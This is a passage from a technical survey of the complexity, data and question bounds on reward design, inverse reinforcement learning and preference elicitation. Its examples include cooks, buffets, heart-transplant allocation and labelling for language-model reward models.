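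Unlike the problem of finding the smallest reward change, this problem has good approximations in two broad cases. The first is an environment shaped like a tree, in which each state can be reached from only one other state. There, an algorithm can do at least as well as the best solution within the budget if it is allowed to overspend by a chosen percentage, which can be as small as 1% or less. The smallest bonus that changes the driver's mind leaves him exactly as well off as he would have been with no bonuses, so the bonus needed at one point doesn't depend on the bonuses further along. The algorithm can therefore work backwards from the end of the tree. The second case is an environment where every action has a predictable effect and the number of steps is limited.

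The buffet proof uses both shared states and random events. One dish's reward affects the robot's decisions about several guests, and the robot can't predict which guest it will meet. Trees have no shared states, and predictable environments have no random events. This suggests that approximation is so hard because of the combination, though the two papers measure costs differently.

If the principal can't see what the agent does and must pay according to outcomes, a single-step problem is still easy. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard solution, which uses one linear program per action to find the cheapest payments that would make the agent choose that action. For problems with many steps, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* that finding the best payments, even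 approximately, is NP-hard if the payments can't depend on what happened earlier.

The problem becomes easier if payments can depend on the whole history. Bollini and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for nearly optimal history-dependent payments. It replaces the history with a single number, the amount the agent can still expect to earn by following the plan. As with rewards of 0 or 1, restricting the designer to a simpler kind of reward makes the search harder.

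### Building a reward from its parts

Some recent methods avoid the question of which policies a reward will produce. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start from a description of the task, list measurable outcomes, and combine some of them into a weighted sum.

The designer uses a diagram of causes and effects to choose the outcomes. An outcome needs no term of its own if the reward already accounts for all of its direct causes. Suppose the taste of a meal and the waiting time determine a guest's satisfaction. If measuring satisfaction takes 5 units of effort, taste 2 and waiting time 1, the designer should measure taste and waiting time, which together take 3. Finding the selection that requires the least effort takes polynomial time, because it reduces to finding the maximum flow through a network. The designer then sets the weights by asking someone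 to compare pairs of hypothetical outcomes, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

These guarantees assume that the causal diagram is correct, that a weighted sum can represent the person's preferences and that the answers are consistent. The method also relies on people to find measurable outcomes that capture what they care about. The algorithms can't correct a poor choice of outcome, such as rewarding the vacuum robot for collecting dirt.

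Other work keeps the task fixed and makes it easier to learn. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) studies how to redesign a reward to give more useful feedback while ensuring that every policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original.

### Which requirement makes the problem hard

The hardness result of Banihashem and colleagues depends on the requirement to keep changes to the reward function small. They show that, whenever an admissible policy exists, a designer free to make large changes can pick one and reward each of its actions enough that every near-optimal policy is admissible.

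The cost is hard to minimize only because there are so many admissible policies. Given a complete list of them, the designer could use the method for a single target policy to estimate each one's cost, then choose the policy with the lowest estimate. This would take time polynomial in the length of the list. But a short description of admissible actions can represent exponentially many policies, so this procedure is then inefficient.

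The tolerance for near-optimal behaviour, ε, matters much less. The hardness theorem holds for every fixed ε above zero. Ben-Porat and colleagues' problem is NP-hard even though they assume that a driver who is indifferent between two routes takes the one that is better for the app.

These results are therefore most relevant to designers who are penalized for each change to an existing reward or must preserve most of it. A designer who can write a reward from scratch avoids this source of hardness, but still has to know which behaviour is acceptable and how the environment works. Both papers assume this knowledge.

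## Bounds on data and computation: inferring a reward from behaviour

Inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour is computationally easy in the textbook form of inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that a given policy is optimal for exactly the reward functions that satisfy a set of linear inequalities.

### A linear program for rewards

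Suppose the robot knows every transition probability and the cook's whole policy, and assumes her policy is optimal. Each state s has an unknown reward R(s). The inequalities follow in four steps.

1. In every state, call the cook's own choice action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities when she takes it, and Pₐ the table for another action a.
2. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
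3. Her policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to more valuable states on average: P₁V ≥ PₐV for every a.
4. Substituting for V gives (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Only R is unknown in the last line. With 100 states and 5 actions, this gives 400 linear inequalities in 100 unknowns, and linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because too many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a cook can be in the kitchen or the garden, and at each step she can stay or cross over. She always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Let the rewards be x for the kitchen and y for the garden, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The kitchen is worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x, and the garden is worth y + 0.9 × 10x = y + 9x. Her policy is optimal if 10x ≥ y + 9x, which means x ≥ y. The rewards (1, 0), (100, 99) and (−3, −5) all fit, as does (0, 0),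 which makes every policy optimal.

To pick one answer, Ng and Russell added an objective, which *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) restates. The program maximizes the sum over states of the gap between the chosen action and the next best one, minus λ times the total size of the rewards. In the two-room house with rewards between −1 and 1, this is 2(x − y) − λ(|x| + |y|). If λ is 1, the program returns 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the garden. If λ is 3, it returns zero for both. The cook behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the programmer's choice of λ.

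Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change which policies are best. Other ambiguity matters when circumstances change. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) gives the example of someone who can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and who always takes the muffin. Her choices don't reveal that she likes cake almost as much and hates the soup. A robot would need this information to order something else when the muffins run out, and could get it by watching her on a day without muffins.

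### How much data the whole set needs

Finding one reward that fits is trivial, since zero always does. Theorists therefore usually study a harder task, which is to estimate the "feasible set" of all rewards that fit. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, use an explicit formula for its members. For a task with a fixed number of steps, and rewards that can depend on the step, the state and the action, it is

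r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − L(s, a),

where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. V can be any assignment of values to states at each step. L is zero for the actions the cook takes and can be any loss of zero or more for the actions she avoids.

With 100 states, 5 actions and one chosen action per state, each step has 500 unknown rewards. The formula also has 500 free values, 100 of V and 400 of L. Watching the cook therefore determines none of the rewards exactly and shows only that the 400 values of L are not negative.

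Estimating the feasible set still takes a lot of data, because the robot usually has to learn how the environment works. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner try any action in any state and see what happens next. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reward function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε everywhere, and vice versa. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Metelli and colleagues proved that in the worst case the number of samples must grow in proportion to

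(H³ · S · A / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S),

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Halving ε quadruples this, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight.

For 12 steps, 100 states, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the expression comes to about 9 billion, but the theorem's small constants reduce the lower bound to about 1.8 million samples. Metelli and colleagues showed that sampling every state and action equally often is enough, with an upper bound that grows at the same rate apart from logarithmic factors. In this example the upper bound is about 775 billion samples, so the number needed for a particular kitchen remains uncertain by a factor of several hundred thousand.

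These are samples of the environment, since the theorem assumes that the learner already knows the cook's policy. The bound depends on S² because the learner must recover the whole feasible set. For any of the 100 states, some reward in the set may give that state a high value, so the robot must know fairly precisely how often each action leads to each state. In the proof, each action makes some next states slightly more likely and others slightly less, and the learner must distinguish exponentially many such patterns.

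Restricting the possible rewards can make the inference more sensitive to small errors. Suppose a cook always uses the left oven and never the right one. The right oven produces a crisp crust exactly half the time. If rewards can depend only on the crust, and the left oven produces a crisp one 50.1% of the time, she must like crisp crusts at least as much as soft ones. If the figure is 49.9%, she must like soft crusts at least as much as crisp ones. The robot would have to watch about 680,000 loaves to tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way. Metelli and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that a tiny error about the environment can produce a completely different feasible set. This doesn't happen if the reward can also depend on the action, because the cook may simply like using the left oven.

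Zhao and colleagues dropped the assumption that the robot can try any action in any state. In their offline setting, it has only a fixed set of recordings. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward wherever the recordings are sparse. With high probability, the estimate is then never above the true reward, so a robot that plans with it won't seek out sparsely recorded situations because their reward was overestimated. The number of recordings needed grows with the number of states, S, and with a coefficient that measures how poorly the recordings cover the situations that matter. It also includes a factor that can be as large as S, because the estimate has to work for every reward in the set at once.

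Apart from that last factor, the bound resembles the one for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which is why Zhao and colleagues call the inverse problem "no harder than standard RL" in this setting. They also proved a lower bound that nearly matches the upper bound when there are at least as many actions as states. A real kitchen has far more states than actions, so the exact amount of data needed there is still unknown. That amount also depends on how often the cook does each thing she considers acceptable. If she uses the microwave only once in a thousand dinners, the robot may need thousands of dinners to learn that she considers it acceptable.

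### Large state spaces

These bounds are polynomial in the number of states S, but they can still be impractically large, because 30 yes/no features give about a billion states. A common remedy is to assume a linear MDP, in which weighted sums of a modest number d of known features determine both the transitions and the rewards. The amount of data ordinary reinforcement learning needs then depends on d and not on S.

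Lazzati and colleagues proved that, even in a linear MDP with a cook who never acts at random, estimating the feasible set requires a number of observations of her choices that grows at least in proportion to the number of states. If the robot already knows her policy, this dependence disappears.

Lazzati and colleagues give the robot an easier task. Given a candidate reward, it calculates how far the cook's behaviour would fall short of the best possible under that reward. A small shortfall means the candidate is compatible with what she does. In the muffin example, her true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A candidate that swaps the muffin and the cake has a shortfall of only 0.01, although the feasible set excludes it. A candidate that gives the soup 1 and the others −1 has a shortfall of 2. Their algorithm estimates the shortfall for any candidate in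 a linear MDP, and the amount of data it needs depends on d and H but not on S.

The drawback is that bad candidates can pass. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has a shortfall of 0.01, and a robot that adopted it would serve her soup whenever it could. Lazzati and colleagues say that their method can't identify the true reward without further information, such as her stated preferences.

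Later work relaxed the assumption that the demonstrator is perfect. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to demonstrators who fall short of optimal behaviour by an amount within a known range, and the data needed grows at the same rates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators and proves that the feasible set shrinks as demonstrations are added. A person's errors are therefore no obstacle if the robot knows roughly how large they are.

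### Where computing becomes hard

All of this takes polynomial time when the states are listed explicitly. It becomes intractable when the problem has a shorter description than a list of its states, or when the explanation must have a special form.

The linear program has one unknown per state, so as it stands it is far too large to solve for the 30-feature kitchen. Even checking a single candidate reward can be hard, because it involves planning. Suppose a cook makes tea and stops. The reward "1 for tea and 1 for cake" explains this only if she had no way to reach the cake, and deciding whether she had one is the PSPACE-complete larder problem again. Methods that try many candidates repeat this work for each one. At 18 minutes per pass over the 30-feature kitchen, one pass for each of 1,000 candidates takes 12.5 days.

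Inferring a goal can be hard because there are many candidates, even when each is easy to check. Suppose a cook tries one new dish every evening and finishes it only if it contains at least one ingredient she likes. The robot starts with a 10% chance that she likes any given ingredient. After she has finished fifty dishes in a row, the most probable set of liked ingredients is the smallest set that includes something from every dish. This is the buffet problem again, with dishes in place of guests and ingredients in place of menu items, so finding the most probable goal is NP-hard.

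The inference becomes easy if she likes only a few things. Suppose every dish has two ingredients and she likes at most ten. The robot takes a dish it hasn't explained yet, tries each of its two ingredients in turn as one she likes, and moves on to the next unexplained dish. After ten choices it has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to consider, however many dishes and ingredients there are. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2013) apply this approach to human psychology in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*. People guess one another's goals in moments even though the inference is hard in the worst case, so the researchers look for features of everyday situations that make it tractable, which seems the right response to the hardness result.

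Inferring payoffs is not necessarily harder when several people interact. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2015) studies games that have short descriptions and in which the players' behaviour is an equilibrium with shared signals. The condition that no player would gain by deviating is again a linear inequality in the unknown payoffs, and the paper gives a polynomial-time method for finding payoffs that fit the behaviour. Finding payoffs that explain an equilibrium can therefore be easier than finding an equilibrium. But if the observer must also work out which players affect one another, the problem is NP-hard in general.

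Explaining inconsistent choices is a last source of hardness. Suppose a cook picks one dish from each of many menus, and a robot draws an arrow from each chosen dish to the dishes she passed over. A single ranking explains her picks if the arrows form no cycle, which is easy to check. But she may have one ranking for weekdays, one for Sundays and one for when she is ill, and the robot doesn't know which applied when. *The Computational Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2010) showed that finding a small number of rankings that together explain all the choices is intractable in general.

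To see why, suppose we want to seat guests at three tables so that no two enemies share a table. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. We name a dish after each guest and create a menu for each guest with their own dish and their enemies' dishes. From each menu, the cook picks that guest's own dish. If Ann and Bob are enemies, both menus contain both their dishes, but the cook picks Ann's from hers and Bob's from his, so no single ranking explains both picks. If a group contains no enemies, a ranking with all their dishes at the top explains every pick from their menus. So three rankings can explain all the picks exactly when three tables can seat all the guests without putting enemies together.

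### Goals and errors

The most fundamental obstacle to inferring a reward from behaviour is that the inference depends on how good the person is at getting what they want. This problem is separate from running time. Suppose a cook starts dinner at 7 every evening and serves it at 9. She may want to serve it at 9, or she may want to serve it earlier but keep underestimating how long it takes to cook.

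| Assumption about how she plans | Goal that fits | How a robot might help |
|---|---|---|
| She underestimates how long cooking takes | Dinner at 8 | Start the rice early |
| She always does what is best for her goal | Dinner at 9 | Keep to her schedule |
| She acts from habit, whatever her goal | Any goal, or none | No particular way |
| She always does what is worst for her goal | Any time but 9 | Stop her from serving at 9 |

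Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this formally in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model the link between goals and behaviour as a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward explain a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward R, some planner fits, such as the one that returns π for every reward.

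Watching the cook on a day without muffins does not help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows exactly what she would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward.

Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, and show that preferring simple explanations doesn't help either.

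1. Any planner and reward that explain the policy also give a program for the policy, obtained by applying one to the other. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a degenerate explanation. One is that the cook acts from habit and has a reward of zero. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever she does.
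3. These degenerate explanations are therefore among the simplest. If the simplest explanation takes a million bits and the extra lines take 200, they take at most 1,000,200.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. The true explanation therefore has a rival of almost the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. An accurate account of someone's biases must explain, for example, why an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about what counts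 as irrational. The claim about complexity is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't need it, because the rival explanation with the minus sign is enough to show that simplicity can't separate a person's goals from their opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered measures of complexity that count running time as well as length, which penalise explanations that are short but slow to run. The degenerate habit explanation avoids this penalty because running it takes about as long as running the policy. More observations or computing power wouldn't help the robot choose between the explanations, even if P were proved equal to NP, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation.

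*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the paper, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will change their relative probability, and anyone who only wants predictions can use either. But a robot that has to act on the cook's preferences can't use just any explanation, since one leads it to start the rice early and another to stop her from serving dinner.

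### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. These beliefs, which the paper calls normative assumptions, can't be deduced from behaviour alone. The practical question is how much a designer has to assume.

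A standard assumption is that people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value. If curry is worth 2 to the cook and soup 1, she picks curry about 73% of the time. We can infer from that percentage how much more she likes curry, whereas if she always picked the better dish, we could infer only that she likes it more. But the assumption treats errors as random, so a cook who is late every evening by mistake would appear to prefer being late.

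Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the errors from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because the minus signs still cancel in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot knows what she wants in some of the tasks. If the robot knows that she wanted to serve dinner at 8 on her birthday but served it at 9, it can learn how she misjudges time and apply this to other evenings.

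The researchers tested the idea on simulated agents crossing a small grid. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident or underconfident about the risk of slipping, and some gave in to small rewards along the way. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned, then used it to search for the rewards that best explained the agents' routes. Learning the biases gave better results than assuming the wrong ones. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its inaccuracy worsened the results far more than learning the biases improved them. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers need a middle ground between learning from data and building in known human biases. Their experiment shows that the impossibility theorem is easy to avoid in theory, but that avoiding it doesn't yet produce good estimates of the reward.

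Even a complete model of how someone makes decisions may leave her preferences ambiguous. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) used simulated players of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. The observer knew how the players made decisions but not how much weight they gave to wealth, fairness and social norms. Different weights could still produce the same behaviour. The observer could estimate the weights when the observations were numerous and varied, so more data can reduce this ambiguity.

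*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that people's values support one another in predictable ways: someone who gets a flu shot values being vaccinated because she values her health, and she values her health because being ill is unpleasant. A system that knows some of her values can infer others, including her attitude to large-scale catastrophes, without seeing her in one. This could greatly reduce the data that a system needs. But the inference assumes that people choose sensible means to their ends, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a designer must supply, so the argument doesn't refute them.

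Another approach is to match the expert's performance without identifying her reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as how spicy dinner is and how late it arrives. A robot that matches the cook's average on every feature gets as much reward as she does, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm finds a policy that performs as well as the expert, but it isn't guaranteed to recover her true reward. But a robot that matches the cook's averages also serves dinner at 9, as she does. To do better than her, it has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

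Inspecting how a decision-maker reaches a choice might reveal its reward when behaviour alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against a very confident opponent, Bob, and calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. She calls either way, but judging from the cards takes a different algorithm than judging from Bob's behaviour, and someone who could inspect the algorithm might tell which she was using. This works only if the observer can tell what the internal variables stand for, which is much harder for a brain than for a short program with helpful labels.

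The robot could also ask the cook when she wants dinner. But her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and is consistent with her always saying the opposite of what she wants. Treating answers as evidence therefore also requires the mild assumption that people usually know roughly what they want and mean what they say.

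## Bounds on questions: eliciting one person's preferences

Suppose the cook knows what she wants and answers every question truthfully. The robot can then learn her preferences by asking, and the main difficulty is the number of questions it needs. A faster computer doesn't reduce this number, because q yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities, just as when guessing one dish out of 1,000.

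### Ranking eight dishes

There are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 ways to rank m dishes. Each time the robot asks which of two dishes she prefers, it gets one of two answers, so it needs at least log₂(m!) comparisons to find her ranking. This number grows in proportion to m log m. Eight dishes have 40,320 possible rankings, and 15 answers can distinguish only 32,768, so the robot needs at least 16 comparisons.

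As Conitzer (2014) points out in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, this is the same problem as sorting a list. Merge sort, a standard method, comes close to the limit. The robot first splits the dishes into four pairs and ranks each pair, which takes 4 comparisons. It then merges the pairs into two ranked lists of four by repeatedly comparing the best remaining dish from each pair, which takes at most 3 comparisons per list. Merging the two lists takes at most 7 more, so the total is at most 17, compared with 16 for the best possible method.

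### Options on a line

The robot needs to ask fewer questions if her preferences have a known structure. For example, they may be single-peaked, which means that the options lie on a line and, on each side of her favourite, she prefers options closer to it. If the options are eight levels of spiciness and her favourite is level 3, she must prefer 4 to 5 and 2 to 1, but she may rank 5 above or below 1.

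Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, note that only the two ends of the line can come last. The robot can therefore compare the ends, put the less preferred one in last place, remove it and repeat.

| Question | Her answer | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 8? | 1 | 8 is last |
| 1 or 7? | 1 | 7 is seventh |
| 1 or 6? | 6 | 1 is sixth |
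| 2 or 6? | 2 | 6 is fifth |
| 2 or 5? | 2 | 5 is fourth |
| 2 or 4? | 4 | 2 is third |
| 3 or 4? | 3 | 4 is second and 3 is first |

This takes m − 1 comparisons, or 7 for eight levels. No method can do better, because there are 2⁷ = 128 single-peaked rankings of eight levels.

Conitzer's own method finds the favourite first. If she prefers level 4 to level 5, her favourite must be 4 or lower, so each question halves the range. The robot finds her favourite after 3 questions and needs at most 6 more to complete the ranking. The maximum of 9 is slightly worse, but a robot that only has to serve her favourite can stop after 3.

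The robot needs even fewer questions for a full ranking if she ranks options purely by their distance from an ideal point and it knows every option's exact position. Each comparison then shows which side of the midpoint between two options her ideal point is on. A hundred options have at most 4,950 midpoints, so 13 comparisons are enough to locate her ideal point among them.

| What the robot must learn | Comparisons for 8 options | Comparisons for 100 options |
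|---|---|---|
| Any ranking | 16 | Between 525 and 573 |
| A single-peaked ranking on a known line | 7 | 99 |
| A ranking by distance from an ideal point | At most 5 | At most 13 |
| Only the favourite, on a known line | 3 | 7 |

These savings depend on preferences being single-peaked, which is plausible for quantities such as a budget or the temperature of a room, but Conitzer knew of no empirical studies of how often voters' preferences have this form. Dey and Misra (2018), in *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees*, studied a weaker assumption, in which the options form a tree and preferences are single-peaked along every path through it. If the tree has ℓ end points, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to m log ℓ in the worst case. A line has only two end points, so this gives the same rate as before. If every other option branches directly off a single central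 one, ℓ is almost m and the assumption saves very little.

### Combinations of features

Preferences over combinations are harder to learn because there are so many combinations. If the cook is planning a party and can afford exactly 10 of 20 possible features, such as live music or a cheese course, she has 184,756 combinations to choose from.

It doesn't help the robot to know that her preferences are monotone, meaning that an extra feature never makes a party worse, because none of the 184,756 combinations contains another. If she has one favourite and is indifferent between all the others, the robot could need more than 92,000 comparisons to find the favourite, because each comparison tests at most two combinations. She could instead describe her favourite by answering "yes" or "no" for each of the 20 features, so for one person the difficulty comes partly from allowing only comparisons.

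With two people, eliciting preferences can remain difficult even if they are allowed to say anything. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model in which an outcome gives each of d features a level of zero or more. The squares of the levels must add up to 1, so raising one level means lowering another. Each person has a monotone utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome and never falls when a level rises. The task is to find an outcome with the highest total utility for the two people. In the worst case, any procedure that succeeds with probability at least 2/3 needs a number of bits of communication that grows exponentially with d.

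The proof is a reduction from set disjointness. In this problem, two people each have a list of items chosen from the same N possibilities, and they must find out whether any item is on both lists. Earlier work had shown that this takes a number of bits proportional to N, even if they may be wrong a third of the time. With 20 features, the reduction works like this:

1. The items are the 184,756 sets of ten features. Each set has a matching outcome that gives its ten features an equal level of about 0.316 and the others zero.
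2. An outcome is worth 1 to a person if it reaches those levels for all ten features of some set on her list. Otherwise it is worth 0. Raising a level can't make it worth less, so her utility is monotone.
3. If an outcome reached those levels and exceeded any of them, its squares would add up to more than 1. The only outcomes worth 1 to her are therefore the ones that exactly match a set on her list.
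4. The highest possible total is 2 if some set is on both lists, and at most 1 if none is. Once the two people have found the best outcome, they need only one more bit to know whether their lists overlap.

The bound also applies to comparisons. Zilberstein and colleagues let the person answer each question with the first outcome, the second, or too close to call. There are at most 3^Q sequences of answers to Q questions, so the answers carry at most Q·log₂3, or about 1.58Q, bits. A procedure that must always be right needs about 184,756 bits in this example, so it needs about 117,000 questions. With 40 features, there are about 138 billion half-size sets.

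A rough approximation doesn't help much, because any method that guaranteed more than half of the best total would still have to find a shared set whenever one existed. But the theorem is about maximizing the sum of two people's utilities. Either person could easily name a set on her own list, and the hard part is finding one that is on both. The theorem still matters for elicitation because anyone who had learned both utility functions in full could calculate the best total without asking more questions. The proof also allows arbitrary lists, whereas real preferences usually have patterns that a robot can use.

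### Linear utilities

The simplest such pattern is a linear utility, which Zilberstein and colleagues assume for the rest of their paper:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The robot now has to learn only d numbers, and each answer rules out many possible values for them. Suppose the cook cares about taste and speed. One dinner scores 0.8 for taste and 0.6 for speed, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. If she prefers the first, her weight for taste is more than 0.5. The robot can then choose a pair of dinners that tests whether that weight is more than 0.75. After five questions in total, the robot has narrowed the weight to a range of width 1/32.

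To estimate a person's utilities over d features to within ε, any method needs a number of questions at least proportional to d·log(1/ε). This bound grows only linearly with d, and an existing method nearly achieves it. Zilberstein and colleagues designed another method with a weaker guarantee, under which the number of questions is roughly proportional to d² for a fixed accuracy. In simulations, their method needed almost as few questions as the existing one and made 30% smaller errors when the answers were noisy.

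The method has two phases. The first keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far and asks the person to compare two outcomes that a central set rates as equal. Either answer then rules out a large share of the remaining sets. The second phase starts from a long list of candidate outcomes, asks the person to rank a small random sample, and eliminates every candidate that the ranking proves to be no better than the best one in the sample.

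### Heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues used this method to ask people how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Participants compared the results of two whole allocation systems on six measures, including the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups. Earlier studies often asked instead which of two patients should have priority.

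The 26 people who finished, all recruited through academic communities, answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 40. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8 questions. Life years received the largest average weight (0.37), followed by survival on the waiting list (0.28). The distance hearts travel received the smallest (0.04).

Each participant then answered ten more questions as a test. The learned weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". Most of the errors involved close choices. Accuracy rose to 91% when the researchers also accepted predictions that were off by no more than 0.1 in estimated utility.

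The researchers also gave three language models the participants' earlier answers and written explanations, to see whether a more flexible method would predict better. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the linear weights predicted 82% of answers correctly and the best language model 79%. The difference is only four answers out of 130, and two of the three models were small, so this is weak evidence that people's preferences are linear.

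Finally, the researchers trained an allocation policy to maximize the average of the participants' utility functions and tested it in a simulation based on US records from April to December 2019.

| Policy | Share of the best possible utility | Life years gained per heart | Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | 66% | 4.5 | 58.8% |
| Most life years gained | 92% | 10.2 | 60.8% |
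| Trained on the elicited utility | 95% | 10.1 | 66.2% |

The best possible utility here is what a planner who knew the future could achieve. A policy that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years already reaches 92% of it, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on asking anyone questions. The questions seem to have mattered more for fairness, because they led the optimizer to raise the transplant rates of disadvantaged groups. The 95% shows that the policy is good at maximizing the elicited utility, but not that this utility captures what people value.

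A linear utility could miss some of what people value about fairness. Suppose someone wants two groups of patients to have equal transplant rates, and so prefers 60% for both groups to 80% for one and 40% for the other, whichever group does better. No linear utility can represent this preference, because the equal outcome is the average of the two unequal ones, so its utility is the average of their utilities and can't be higher than both. A linear utility also can't represent a minimum standard, such as a survival rate that must never fall below some level.

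The robot can allow for some of these preferences without needing exponentially many questions. For example, it could add a weight for every pair of features. With 20 features, this means 210 weights instead of 20, which requires many more questions but far fewer than 117,000.

### Knowing when to stop

Deciding whether the robot has asked enough questions can be computationally hard, but it is easy for one person with a linear utility. To check whether another outcome could still beat the current best one, the robot uses linear programming to look for weights that fit all the answers so far and favour the other outcome. This takes polynomial time. Zilberstein and colleagues ran such checks on millions of candidates in seconds.

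*Vote Elicitation*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, shows that deciding whether missing votes could still change an election's winner can be intractable. The problem is NP-complete for the single transferable vote, even if only one vote is missing. In this system, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out in each round, and those votes pass to the voters' next choices. For the other voting rules they studied, a simple method solves the problem in polynomial time.

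Choosing whom to ask is hard for most of these rules, even for someone who already knows how everybody will vote and only needs to collect enough votes to prove the result. For approval voting, the proof uses the version of the buffet problem in which each dish suits exactly three guests. Each guest becomes a candidate, and each dish becomes a voter who approves of its three guests and of one extra candidate, who wins. Other voters approve only of the winner. A small set of votes can prove the result only if it leaves every guest far enough behind the winner, which requires a set of dishes that together serve every guest exactly once.

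### Noisy answers about language models

Developers of language models ask people similar questions. Labellers compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The labellers' answers are noisy, so developers need to ask more questions. If a labeller picks the response she really prefers 90% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right 97% of the time. If she picks it only 55% of the time, it takes about 270 answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

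The number of labels needed therefore depends heavily on how close the responses are. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presents a method for choosing which pairs to ask about, with a bound on the number of labels that adapts to the particular problem. If the probability of each answer follows a standard formula based on the difference in reward, and these differences are limited, the bound's main term is within a constant factor of the fewest labels any method could need. Real models may not meet such conditions. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), which analyses a similar problem, states that its assumptions may hold only approximately for large language models.

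People's choices may not fit any ranking. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes a way to rank n models with about n log n comparisons, each based on many human judgements, but notes that preferences can form cycles. If people prefer model A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking agrees with all three results, however many more questions researchers ask.

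## Bounds on communication: agreement among many people and AI systems

A robot that helps a single cook can treat her answers as final. But when several people and AI systems each know something the others don't, they must exchange messages to reach a shared judgement. Communication bounds describe how many messages this takes.

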